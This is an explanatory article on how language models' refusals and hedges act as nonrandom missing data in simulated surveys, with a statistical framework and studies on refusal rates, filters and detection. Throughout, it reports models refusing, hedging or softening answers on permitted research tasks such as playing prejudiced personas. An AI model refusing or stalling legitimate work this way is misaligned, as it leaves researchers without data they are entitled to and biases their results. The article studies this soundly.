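# When language models refuse: nonrandom missing data in simulated surveys and other research uses

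## What makes a refusal missing data?

In silicon sampling, a large language model is given descriptions of people and produces simulated survey answers. Researchers use it to try out questionnaires, to run a cheap version of an experiment before paying human participants, and sometimes to replace a poll. On sensitive subjects the models may decline to answer or evade the question, and they do so more often for some opinions, people and questions than for others. The answers the researcher gets are then a selected sample of the ones they set out to collect. Statisticians call this nonrandom missing data and have had a theory of it for half a century.

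In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models unfinished first-person statements to complete. In one of them, the speaker is a White person who dislikes Black people and has been asked for an opinion on them, and the text stops where the speaker's reply would begin. One completion to a prompt of this kind was "I cannot provide a response that promotes discriminatory or racist beliefs", followed by an offer to help with something else. A researcher studying how prejudiced people talk about the groups they dislike would learn nothing from this simulated respondent.

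A persona is the description of the person the model has to answer as, here a race and an attitude. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), who coined the term silicon sampling, based their personas in *Out of One, Many* on real people. For each participant in several large US surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as ideology, party, race, sex and age, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue it. In the standard procedure, described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the researcher prompts a model with many personas, treats each output as one draw from the answers such a person might give, and combines the draws into an estimate for the population.

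A refusal is an output in which the model declines to do the task. Refusals come mostly from safety training, in which developers turn a base model, trained only to continue text, into an aligned model, partly by training it on offensive requests paired with refusals. A hedge avoids the position asked for without declining outright, by giving a neutral, balanced, moralising or partial answer. Lyman and colleagues print a long hedge that praises the speaker's respect for Asian people, warns against reducing a whole group to a single statement, and proposes a more tactful sentence, but never gives the persona's opinion. Hedging can be much more common than refusal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5 declined 1% of requests but volunteered hedges or counterarguments in 37% of cases where the user wanted one side. For Grok 4.3 the figures were 10% and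 30%.

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) want simulated data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. They consider refusals generally harmful to that aim, partly because prompts written to get around a refusal can interfere with the variables being tested. They also say an accurate simulation has to reproduce people's mistakes and prejudices. For example, if English people have a wrong idea of the French, simulated English people should have it too.

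### Three kinds of gap

Let X be the persona and question in the researcher's prompt, and let Y be the answer. The response indicator, R, is 1 when the data file holds a usable answer and 0 when it does not. For the respondent above, the researcher knows X, R is 0, and Y is blank. The options for handling the blank depend on how R relates to Y. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) made this the central problem of the subject by asking when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing.

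Suppose the provider's servers go down for ten minutes while the personas are running in shuffled order. The lost answers are missing completely at random: whether an answer is missing is unrelated to anything in the data, seen or unseen. In symbols,

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0).

If an outage interrupts a survey run from a shuffled file, the sample shrinks, but the remaining answers resemble the lost ones. Had the file been sorted by party, the same outage might have removed most of the Republicans' answers.

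Now suppose a model refuses more often for Muslim personas than for Christian ones, and that within each religion a warm answer is as likely to vanish as a cold one. These answers are missing at random, because whether one is missing depends only on things the researcher observed, in this case the persona's religion:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X).

The file has too few answers from Muslim personas, but those it has are a fair sample of what Muslim personas would have said. Some real cases roughly fit this pattern. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured refusals under different personas on tasks as harmless as judging how one sentence relates to another. A hostile answer is hardly possible on such a task, so the persona or the wording is the more likely cause of a refusal. In an extreme example from *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked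 to fill in an 18-item questionnaire as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. It rejected the persona in all 173 recorded runs (seven more runs failed), yet it answered every item under three other identities. The persona alone determines R here, so the condition holds, but this is of little use because the file contains no answers from this persona that could stand in for the missing ones.

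X also includes the question. When *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models how favourably the public saw the 2024 US presidential candidates, Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump.

The hard case is a model that refuses because the answer would be hostile. Two personas might share an age, a religion and a party, but one would have given a mild answer about immigrants and the other a hostile one, and the model refuses only the hostile one. Such answers are missing not at random, because the probability that an answer is missing, P(R = 0 | X, Y), still depends on the unseen answer Y when the observed characteristics X are held fixed. The recorded answers are then too mild within every group, and sorting them by age or party will not reveal the bias.

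A refusal can depend on an answer that was never written. Suppose a researcher runs the same prompt a hundred times. Seventy runs give an answer, nearly all of them mild, and the other thirty give refusals where the model would otherwise have given hostile answers. Whether the model answers (R) then depends on the answer it would have given (Y), even though the prompt never changed.

The classification also depends on what the researcher wrote into the prompt. Lyman and colleagues' prompts state the attitude, so dislike of the group is part of X, and a refusal triggered by the word "dislike" is missing at random. In an ordinary silicon sample, the prompt gives demographic facts and the model has to supply the attitude, so the same refusal would be missing not at random.

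Rubin's labels have caused confusion. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) records the complaint that "random", in missing at random, means random only given the observed data. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the 1976 paper never mentions missing completely at random, and that later authors used "missing at random" for two different conditions, one on the gaps that actually occurred and one on every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. The difference matters for simulated surveys. A run in which the model refused nothing has no gaps, so it trivially meets the condition on actual gaps, but it still breaks the condition on possible gaps if the model is prone to refusing to give hostile answers.

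The textbook chapter *Concepts in incomplete data* explains that no test on the recorded data can tell missing at random from missing not at random, because the information the test needs is missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* reprints Rubin's advice that statisticians should "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data" far more often. In principle, someone running a simulated survey can follow this advice more easily than a pollster, because they can run the process again, change one word of the persona, and read what the model wrote instead of an answer.

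### The model's average and the public's

A researcher with a partly blank file may be after either of two numbers. The model quantity is the average of what the model would have answered if it had never refused. The population quantity is the average of what the real people being simulated would answer. The error in a silicon estimate of public opinion splits along the same line:

recorded average − population quantity = (recorded average − model quantity) + (model quantity − population quantity).

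Refusals create the gap between the recorded average and the model quantity. Filling in every blank with exactly the answer the model would have given would close that gap, but it would not bring the model's answers any closer to people's.

Argyle and colleagues write V for a person's vote and B for the backstory. Drawing the backstories from a representative national survey gives the sample the right mix of people, but the accuracy of the estimate of V still depends on how closely the model's P(V|B), the distribution of votes given a backstory, matches that of real voters.

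Simulated answers are often far from accurate, even when none are missing. In one demonstration in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, an aligned model answered all 200 separate calls but gave the same answer every time, when the correct split was 70 to 30. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work on the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones, which rose to 0.52 when the prompt named the country. Pew Research Center, the US polling organisation, reports that in its own and others' trials, AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement, and capture Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones.

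Filling in refused answers can make a population estimate worse. Suppose 40 of 100 personas would give a hostile answer if the model never refused, and the model refuses for half of those 40. Then 20 of the 80 recorded answers are hostile, or 25%. If the true figure among people is 30%, the recorded data are off by five points, while perfectly repaired data, at 40%, would be off by ten. It therefore matters that researchers state whether a correction is meant to recover the model's rate without refusals or the rate among people. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), better prompts, fine-tuning and similar repairs may be enough for exploratory work, but they lack the formal statistical guarantees that would support a firm conclusion about human behaviour.

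### Does a refusal hide an answer?

Treating a refusal as missing data assumes that there is an answer behind it. Roderick Little and Donald Rubin's textbook, as quoted in *Concepts in incomplete data*, makes it a key assumption that gaps "hide the true values that are meaningful for analysis". This assumption can fail. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) gives the example of an AIDS trial that tracks patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune cells in the blood. A patient who moves to another city still has a count that nobody measured, but if a patient has died, it is far from clear that any count is missing.

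A sceptic would say that a refusing model, like the dead patient, has no value to be missing. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. When the models were not instructed to choose, even the most compliant one gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time, and four never gave a valid answer. In 95 of the 100 invalid answers that the researchers read closely, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion; 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were refusals. The researchers argue that if a model picks a side only when forced, its choice is poor evidence about the model. The forced answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex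 outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a language model can play any number of characters and has no "true authentic voice" underneath. For example, a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not settle on one. It produces replies consistent with its earlier replies, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object. On this account, an answer to a survey question would likewise not exist until the model generated it.

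The sceptic has a good case when the study is about the model's own opinions, where a refusal is better treated as a result than as a gap. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* treats Sonnet's rejection of the tax evader this way. But a silicon sample is about the person simulated, and that person has an answer. In Argyle and colleagues' design, every simulated respondent had a human counterpart who had done the same task, so the human data would contain the value missing after a refusal. Where the persona fits many people, the missing value is the average of their answers. Real accountants who help their clients evade taxes have views on whether the world is a safe place, so that average exists even if Claude refuses to answer.

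The model quantity, "what the model would have answered", is defined only for a stated procedure for getting the answer, and different procedures can give different results. The model that gave one answer 200 times described the 70 to 30 split correctly when the prompt asked for the whole distribution at once. In *Think Again!* (2025), GPT models refused most when asked directly and much less when prompted to reason first. Once the model version, the prompt, the instruction to choose and the number of runs are fixed, the result is as well defined as any other measurement, though it describes only one model under one procedure. This holds even in twenty questions, where the model has no object in mind but there is a definite distribution of objects it would name. Some models give almost no valid answers however forceful the prompt, as Röttger and colleagues found with the two GPT-4 versions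 they tested, and for those models a forced-choice model quantity hardly exists.

There is some evidence that a model can hold a position that its output doesn't show. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied a model whose advice followed the user's political lean almost perfectly. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, still identified the side the model itself takes with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. This is only indirectly relevant to refusals, because the model was giving advice rather than refusing, and the position was its own rather than a persona's. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model has no position when its output expresses none.

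### When people decline to answer

People leave survey questions unanswered too, which researchers call item nonresponse. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pervasive problem. In Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had 5,119 respondents, the "No answer" category includes web respondents who skip a question and telephone respondents who refuse to answer it. It also includes telephone respondents who say they don't know, unless the question offered "not sure" as an option.

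In a data file, the blank left by a person who skips a question looks the same as a model's refusal. But when a person skips a question about race, the skip is part of how that person behaves in surveys. It may also be related to the person's opinion. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from the same textbook as *Concepts in incomplete data*, gives the example of people with weaker opinions responding less often. When a model refuses to give hostile answers, the missing opinions are strong ones instead.

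A good simulation should reproduce human nonresponse. If 8% of older men skip a question, about 8% of simulated older men should skip it too, and they should do so in character, not by saying they are an AI assistant. In effect there are two response indicators, one for whether the person would have answered and one for whether the model did, and they can disagree. The model may refuse a question the person would have answered, which leaves a real answer missing. It may also answer a question the person would have skipped, and this error doesn't show up as missing data.

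Analysts can easily lose the distinction. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered comparison of simulated and human answers, excluded human answers coded as missing or as an opt-out, excluded simulated answers that did not match any of the options, and did not impute any values. This rule is defensible for comparing averages among those who answered. But it compares people who chose to answer with personas for whom the model happened to produce a valid option, and these may be different sorts of people.

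## Why do models refuse or hedge when asked to play a person?

A base model is unlikely to refuse, because in the mostly human text it learned to continue, a prejudiced speaker who is asked for an opinion tends to give one. Refusals and hedges come later, from alignment and from filters the provider runs around the model.

### Where an answer can be stopped

After pre-training, developers usually do instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. These pairs include the offensive requests matched with refusals. Lyman and colleagues describe these examples as the main method of curbing unwanted output, and note that they can also teach a model to lecture. Unwanted output can be defined broadly. For example, one toxicity benchmark they quote says that a statement about Black unemployment may be factually correct, but that models should still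 handle such data affirmatively or with caution.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model writes several responses to the same request, an evaluator (usually a person) scores them, and the developers adjust the model towards the responses that scored well. The evaluators judge the responses as those of an assistant. If they prefer gentle answers to harsh ones, the model may stay gentle even when it has to play someone harsh. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that alignment may pull simulated people towards socially accepted responses however varied their personas are, but they add that this needs direct testing.

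Training on refusal examples leads a model to refuse, which leaves a visible blank in the dataset. Preference training can instead change the answer Y itself, so that the dataset contains a mild answer where the base model would have given a hostile one. This changes the model quantity, and no method of filling in blanks can correct it.

Filters are software, separate from the model, that reads the prompt, the output or both. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, scores text for violence, hate, self-harm and similar categories. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research indicating that ChatGPT passes both the user's prompt and the model's reply through this endpoint. A researcher using a programming interface may get an error code instead of text. For some prompts, GPT-5 returned an error code that OpenAI's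 documentation did not list, and the interface of the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "invalid request" when the request was correctly formed.

The kind of missing data a filter creates depends on whether it acts before or after the model writes. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) examined 305 refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one set of medical questions. In 266 of them the response was empty, which suggests a block before the model had written anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning but were still blocked. When a filter checks only the prompt, its decision can't depend on the answer, so the answers it removes are missing at random, given the prompt. Data are missing not at random if the filter checks finished answers and blocks the hostile ones.

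### The same prompts with and without alignment

Lyman and colleagues' first study measured the combined effect of the training steps. They used the base and aligned versions of six open models, 12 in all, from Google (Gemma 2), Meta (Llama 3) and Mistral AI (Mistral and Mixtral). All are from the 2024 generation of models.

Each prompt gave the persona a gender, race, religion, sexuality, political party or, as a harmless control, favourite colour. It then described the persona as liking, disliking, or neither liking nor disliking a group from the same category, and ended where the persona's opinion would begin. Each model received each of the 450 combinations once, for a total of 5,400 outputs. GPT-4o coded each output by answering seven yes-or-no questions about it. In a check of 450 outputs, chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 among three human coders and 0.73 with GPT-4o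 added.

Aligned models tend to reply to an unfinished sentence instead of finishing it, so the researchers tried three prompts on them: the bare text, the text with a request to complete the sentence, and the text with a request to complete it "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant". They gave the base models only the bare text.

Base models refused about 2% of the time, and aligned models up to ten times as often. With the same bare prompt, moralising commentary rose from about 1% of outputs in base models to about 40% in aligned ones, and remarks in the voice of an AI assistant rose from under 1% to two-thirds. The most explicit instruction cut the assistant remarks to almost a quarter. But refusals were more common with added instructions than without, and Lyman and colleagues suspect that a model told to leave out its commentary refuses instead. If they are right, rewriting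 a prompt to remove hedges will turn some of them into refusals.

To compare content, the researchers used the most explicit prompt, which had brought the aligned models closest to the base models. More than 70% of outputs gave an opinion in both groups, but the base models did so over 13 percentage points more often. The opinion matched the attitude stated in the prompt in nearly 80% of base outputs and about 60% of aligned outputs. About a third of base outputs said something negative about the target group, compared with 9% of aligned outputs.

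A third of the prompts stated a dislike, so the base models were negative about as often as the prompts called for. Even if all the aligned models' negative outputs came from personas who disliked the group, only about 27% of those personas said anything negative. The gap between base and aligned models was widest for these personas, so alignment mainly reduced negative opinions. When the persona liked the group, the two kinds of model behaved much more alike, and when it was neutral, the aligned models were slightly more likely to give an opinion that fit the persona.

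If over 70% of aligned outputs gave an opinion but only about 60% fitted the prompt, then roughly a tenth or more gave an opinion that the persona did not hold. In a data file, these would look like ordinary answers rather than blanks.

The sensitivity of the topic explains less of this than one might expect. Favourite colour, the harmless control, produced some of the largest gaps in whether the model gave an opinion at all, while political party produced almost none. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, in another 5,400 outputs, the gaps shrank and the aligned models were slightly more willing than the base models to give an opinion. I suspect that being asked to judge a category of people matters more than which category it is, but party does not fit this well, perhaps because disliking a party is so ordinary.

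Their second study shows that a refusal rate on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. It repeated an exercise in which Americans wrote four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. For each of 1,322 human respondents, the researchers built a persona from ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender, and had all 12 models describe both parties as that persona, for a total of about 31,700 outputs. Refusals fell below 0.1% in both base and aligned models.

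It is unclear which feature of the task removed the refusals. The prompt no longer stated a dislike, it asked for single words, and it told aligned models to reply only with a list. The researchers did not vary these features separately.

Most of the problems were now formatting errors, which were more common in the base models. Five of the six base models kept writing after the fourth word. Gemma 2 9B usually gave only one word in either version, and the researchers dropped both versions from the results.

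Alignment changed the answers even though the models refused almost nothing, so a researcher who checked only the refusal rate would have thought the data complete. The aligned models' words were more positive, less negative and less extreme than the base models'. Alignment brought the models closer to the human respondents on group identities, but it overshot on positive and negative tone and moved them further away on extremity. People and base models both used more negative words about Republicans than about Democrats, and this difference was much smaller in the aligned models.

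### Refusal rates since 2024

Newer models refuse few ordinary questions. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system, AI Watchman, that asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chat model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Refusal rates differed widely between topics, and DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China. Repeating an encyclopaedia is a much milder request than playing a bigot, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse to play hostile personas.

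Most of the drop in the refusal rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may have nothing to do with sensitive content. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those cases, the refusal rates are about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

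Refusals also changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%. That increase came from two pages, so the researchers ran some of the prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular run. A simulated survey that runs over several weeks could therefore lose different answers at the end than at the beginning, and a single run can miss that the model usually refuses a page.

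Refusal may also depend on whether researchers use a model through its chat product or its programming interface. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot questions such as whom to vote for in the 2024 European Parliament election. ChatGPT refused 10% of the questions when the researchers typed them into the chat product and none when they sent them through the programming interface. Copilot, tested only as a chat product, refused 20%. Neither system refused any questions about that year's US presidential election.

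An extra filter around the chat product would explain the ChatGPT result, but the comparison is weak because the researchers collected the typed answers in June 2024 and the others in June 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The 10% figure is also doubtful. The paper's breakdown by country puts refusals of typed questions at 17% in Ireland and 50% in each of the other four countries, so any average of those figures must be at least 17%. The study is a good reason to record which route a researcher used, but it does not establish how much difference the route makes.

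As of 2026, refusal rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the task. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), dozens of models answered questionnaires about work as simulated employees, and refusals were negligible after the software retried failed responses. Among open models, refusal rates also vary by model family. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) manually checked the suspected refusals in a bias evaluation, and every confirmed one came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged output each, and both were false alarms.

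Models still often fail to comply when asked for a negative opinion. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models to name a real institution of a given type that deserved a particular criticism. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 3.7% of the time, Claude Opus 5 29.3% and GPT-5.6 sol 58.8%. Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries and counted partial answers as failures, so these rates understate how often the models comply in general. They still show that current models differ widely on identical questions.

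Jordan also found that the kind of output requested can matter more than the topic. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases.

The highest refusal rates come from provider filters on technical and medical tasks. In a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Claude Fable 5 returned a refusal and no text for 1,115 of 1,122 items, while three other models refused none. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, the filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got through, so it could do the task. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles presented in formal notation but accepted some of those written as prose. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate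 environments, all 3,696 provider refusals came from four Claude models among the 20 tested.

Newer or larger models sometimes refuse more often. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen 200 items for biological risk. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 47% and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 44.5%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-next-80b refused none. This task was not a survey, but a filter that blocks questions about rare diseases could also keep a model from answering as a person who has one.

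### Fewer refusals or more hedging?

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5 to try to replace many refusals with safe completions. Its predecessor, o3, had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made it sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full details when asked in technical language how to set off a firework charge from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information in slightly blunter words.

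The newer method judges the output. During the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each response earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers a suitable alternative or a well-reasoned refusal.

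If a persona prompt calls for a hostile remark about immigrants and the policy treats such a remark as a severe violation, the remark has s = 0 and gets no reward, however well it fits the persona. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helpful, so its reward might be 0.1. A polite paragraph on why some people worry about immigration might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Training would favour the paragraph, which a survey researcher would call a hedge. The numbers are invented, but the ordering follows from the formula whenever the graders find a redirection more helpful than a bare refusal.

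Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, the new method raised helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale, where a hard refusal scores 1, general safety advice that does not do the task scores 2, and a partial answer or useful alternative scores 3. Moving from 1 to 2 or 3 is an improvement for most users, but a researcher who needs the persona's opinion still does not get it, and the missing answer is harder to spot. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research, not limited to OpenAI, that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

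AI Watchman found such replies. GPT-5 offered neutral summaries or versions with passages removed, and some models agreed to repeat a page and then stopped partway. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead wrote that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues left all such replies out of their refusal rates, so GPT-5's 1.2% includes only open refusals.

Hedging differs between models as much as refusal does. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce fallacious arguments. Claude added disclaimers that undercut the argument in about a quarter of its outputs, and in 75.5% under one framing of the request. The other three models nearly always complied or refused without hedging.

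Low refusal rates probably mean few missing answers for ordinary survey questions, but they are poor evidence of this for hostile or one-sided opinions, because current training rewards replies that avoid the position without refusing. Repeating Lyman and colleagues' first study on current models would test this directly, if refusals, hedges and opinions too mild for the person being played were counted together.

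Even that count would miss the answers lost when a model keeps repeating the same one. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and aligned versions of three newer open models on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. The models answered in free text as members of groups such as Republicans or Protestants, and a second model assigned each answer to one of four options. The total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match, averaged 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the aligned ones. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have scored 0.27, closer to the real distribution than any of the aligned models. The researchers attributed the gap to repetition. The aligned models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar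 to one another as the base models' were, measured by their two-word sequences, even at a sampling setting chosen to encourage variety.

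## How are refusals and hedges recorded, or lost?

Whether a refusal leaves a blank in the dataset depends on the researcher's software as well as on the model. Suppose a researcher asks a model, playing a devout Catholic woman, whether abortion should be legal, and the model writes that this is a deeply personal question on which people of faith disagree. The software must classify this text as an answer or a non-answer. If it is a non-answer, the researcher can delete it, ask again, give it a score, or store it in a separate category. The same output can therefore be recorded as a blank cell or as "neither agree nor disagree", or be replaced by a clear opinion from a second attempt.

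### Detecting refusals

Some refusals can be identified from the stop reason, a short code that providers attach to each output to show why the text ended. *GlobeBench* counted a response as a refusal when the code showed that a content filter had ended it, even if some text had come through, as happened in 24 cases. It separately listed four responses that were unusable for other reasons, such as a provider error or text made up only of blank lines. Stop reasons work well for detecting filtered responses, but they miss refusals that the model writes itself, such as "I'd rather not say", because those outputs end normally.

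For those cases, someone has to classify the text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained to detect refusals, and asking another language model to judge. A detector's precision is the share of flagged outputs that are refusals, and its recall is the share of refusals that it flags. Low recall is the greater danger for a simulated survey, because a missed refusal can stay in the data as if it were an answer.

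Keyword search can detect refusals accurately. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, while others implied it only through dialect. The researchers listed refusal phrases after examining 250 samples, then had two reviewers check the keyword search on 504 outputs. All 168 flagged outputs were refusals, for a precision of 1.000. Among the 336 unflagged outputs, one reviewer found three missed refusals and the other found two, for an average recall of 0.985.

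That recall is probably too high for the full dataset. The stratified audit took 42 outputs from each combination of model, topic and detector verdict, so flagged outputs made up a third of the sample but only 7% of the full data (1,743 of 26,412). Two or three misses in the 336 unflagged outputs sampled would mean roughly 150 to 220 misses among all 24,669 unflagged outputs, and a recall of about 0.9. This is still good, though the estimate rests on very few outputs.

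The same method did much worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which compared detectors with human labels on 200 outputs from 32 models. A generic list of 31 phrases had a precision of 93% but found only 53 of the 94 refusals. It missed the others mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. The list would have put the sample's refusal rate at 28.5% instead of 47%. A classifier trained to judge refusals found 87 of the 94, with a few more false alarms, and would have put the rate at 50%. Haq and Saldías probably did better because they wrote their list for their own models and task, with entries such as "provide the full prompt". A list that works in one study therefore needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

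The measured refusal rate depends on the detector, even when the outputs are identical. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) counted refusals in 24.5% of one set of responses using fixed rules, and in 29.5% of the same set using a trained classifier. An apostrophe error also hid refusals in PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments that Bose reran on language models in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026).

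### What counts as a refusal?

Even with a better detector, researchers must decide which outputs count as refusals, and that choice can change the results. Of the 1,743 refusals that Haq and Saldías recorded, all from Gemma, only 38 were explicit. The other 1,705 were what they call soft refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt. When both kinds are counted, Gemma refused most often when the user said he was Black (28.9% of prompts, against 20.7% when he said he was White). Counting only explicit refusals reverses the order, with 7 for the Black user and 15 for the White one, though these counts are too small to support a conclusion about race.

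Haq and Saldías defend the broad definition by noting that the prompts were the same for every user, so real confusion about an unfinished sentence should have affected all users equally. This is good evidence that the stated identity influenced the replies, but weaker evidence that the replies were refusals, since asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is fairly natural. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classifies a reply that only asks for clarification as ambiguous. For a missing-data analysis, R is 0 either way because there is no usable answer. Keeping the categories separate still helps, because a clearer prompt may fix a misunderstanding but not a refusal.

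Hedges are harder to classify than full refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025), agreement with human coders was much weaker on partial refusals than on full ones. Some studies deliberately keep hedges as valid outputs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models draft and edit posts, used a judging model instructed not to count a post as a refusal merely because it moralised.

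### Drop, retry, score or keep

That study then removed every flagged refusal, "to avoid biasing our results". This prevents refusal messages from being analysed as opinions, but the remaining posts are a selected sample unless the refusals are unrelated to content. Haq and Saldías acknowledge this problem in their own work, calling it survivorship bias. They measured tone and accuracy only for answered prompts, which filtered out the most controversial prompts for Gemma.

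Retrying refused questions makes refusals less visible in the data. If a model has an independent 40% chance of refusing each attempt, allowing up to five attempts per question leaves only about 1% of the cells blank. If the file stores only the final answers, the model will appear to almost never refuse.

Scoring a refusal as a failure makes sense when the task has a correct answer. *GlobeBench* does this on the grounds that a simulator that produces no output is useless, and also reports scores that exclude refusals. Opinion questions have no failing score. If 0 means "strongly disagree", recording a refusal as 0 would count it as a strong opinion.

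Bose records explicit refusals as their own outcome and separately reports how often the software failed to extract an answer in each experimental condition. This is the safest choice because anyone with the file can later drop the refusals or impute answers for them, but can't recover refusals that were never recorded.

### One model with four refusal rates

After coding each output, the researcher still has to decide what to count. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in a 20-item questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 personas. The personas matched the demographic make-up of a sample of US women who had had abortions. Each model answered as every persona three times, and only Llama 3.1 8B gave outright refusals, with 52 in the first run, 64 in the second and 55 in the third. From these counts and the numbers of personas refused at least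 once and every time, we can calculate the refusal rate under four different rules.

| What counts as refused | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each refused attempt | 171 of 1,881 | 9.1% |
| A persona refused in at least one run | 107 of 627 | 17.1% |
| A persona refused in at least two runs | 47 of 627 | 7.5% |
| A persona refused in all three runs | 17 of 627 | 2.7% |

Sharma and colleagues used the 17.1% rule to compare groups, but they dropped only the 17 personas that had no valid run. For the other 90, they averaged the valid runs. As a result, 120 of the 171 refused attempts don't appear as missing values in the final dataset, and the scores of 30 personas come from a single run. If refusals are unrelated to the answers the model would have given in those runs, the averages are only less precise. But if the model tends to refuse when its answers would express more stigma, the averages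 are too low. The researchers used a setting with little randomness, so the answers probably varied little between runs and this bias may be small.

Under the "at least one run" rule, the rate can rise but not fall as the researcher adds runs, even if the model doesn't change. Rates from two studies that use this rule with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

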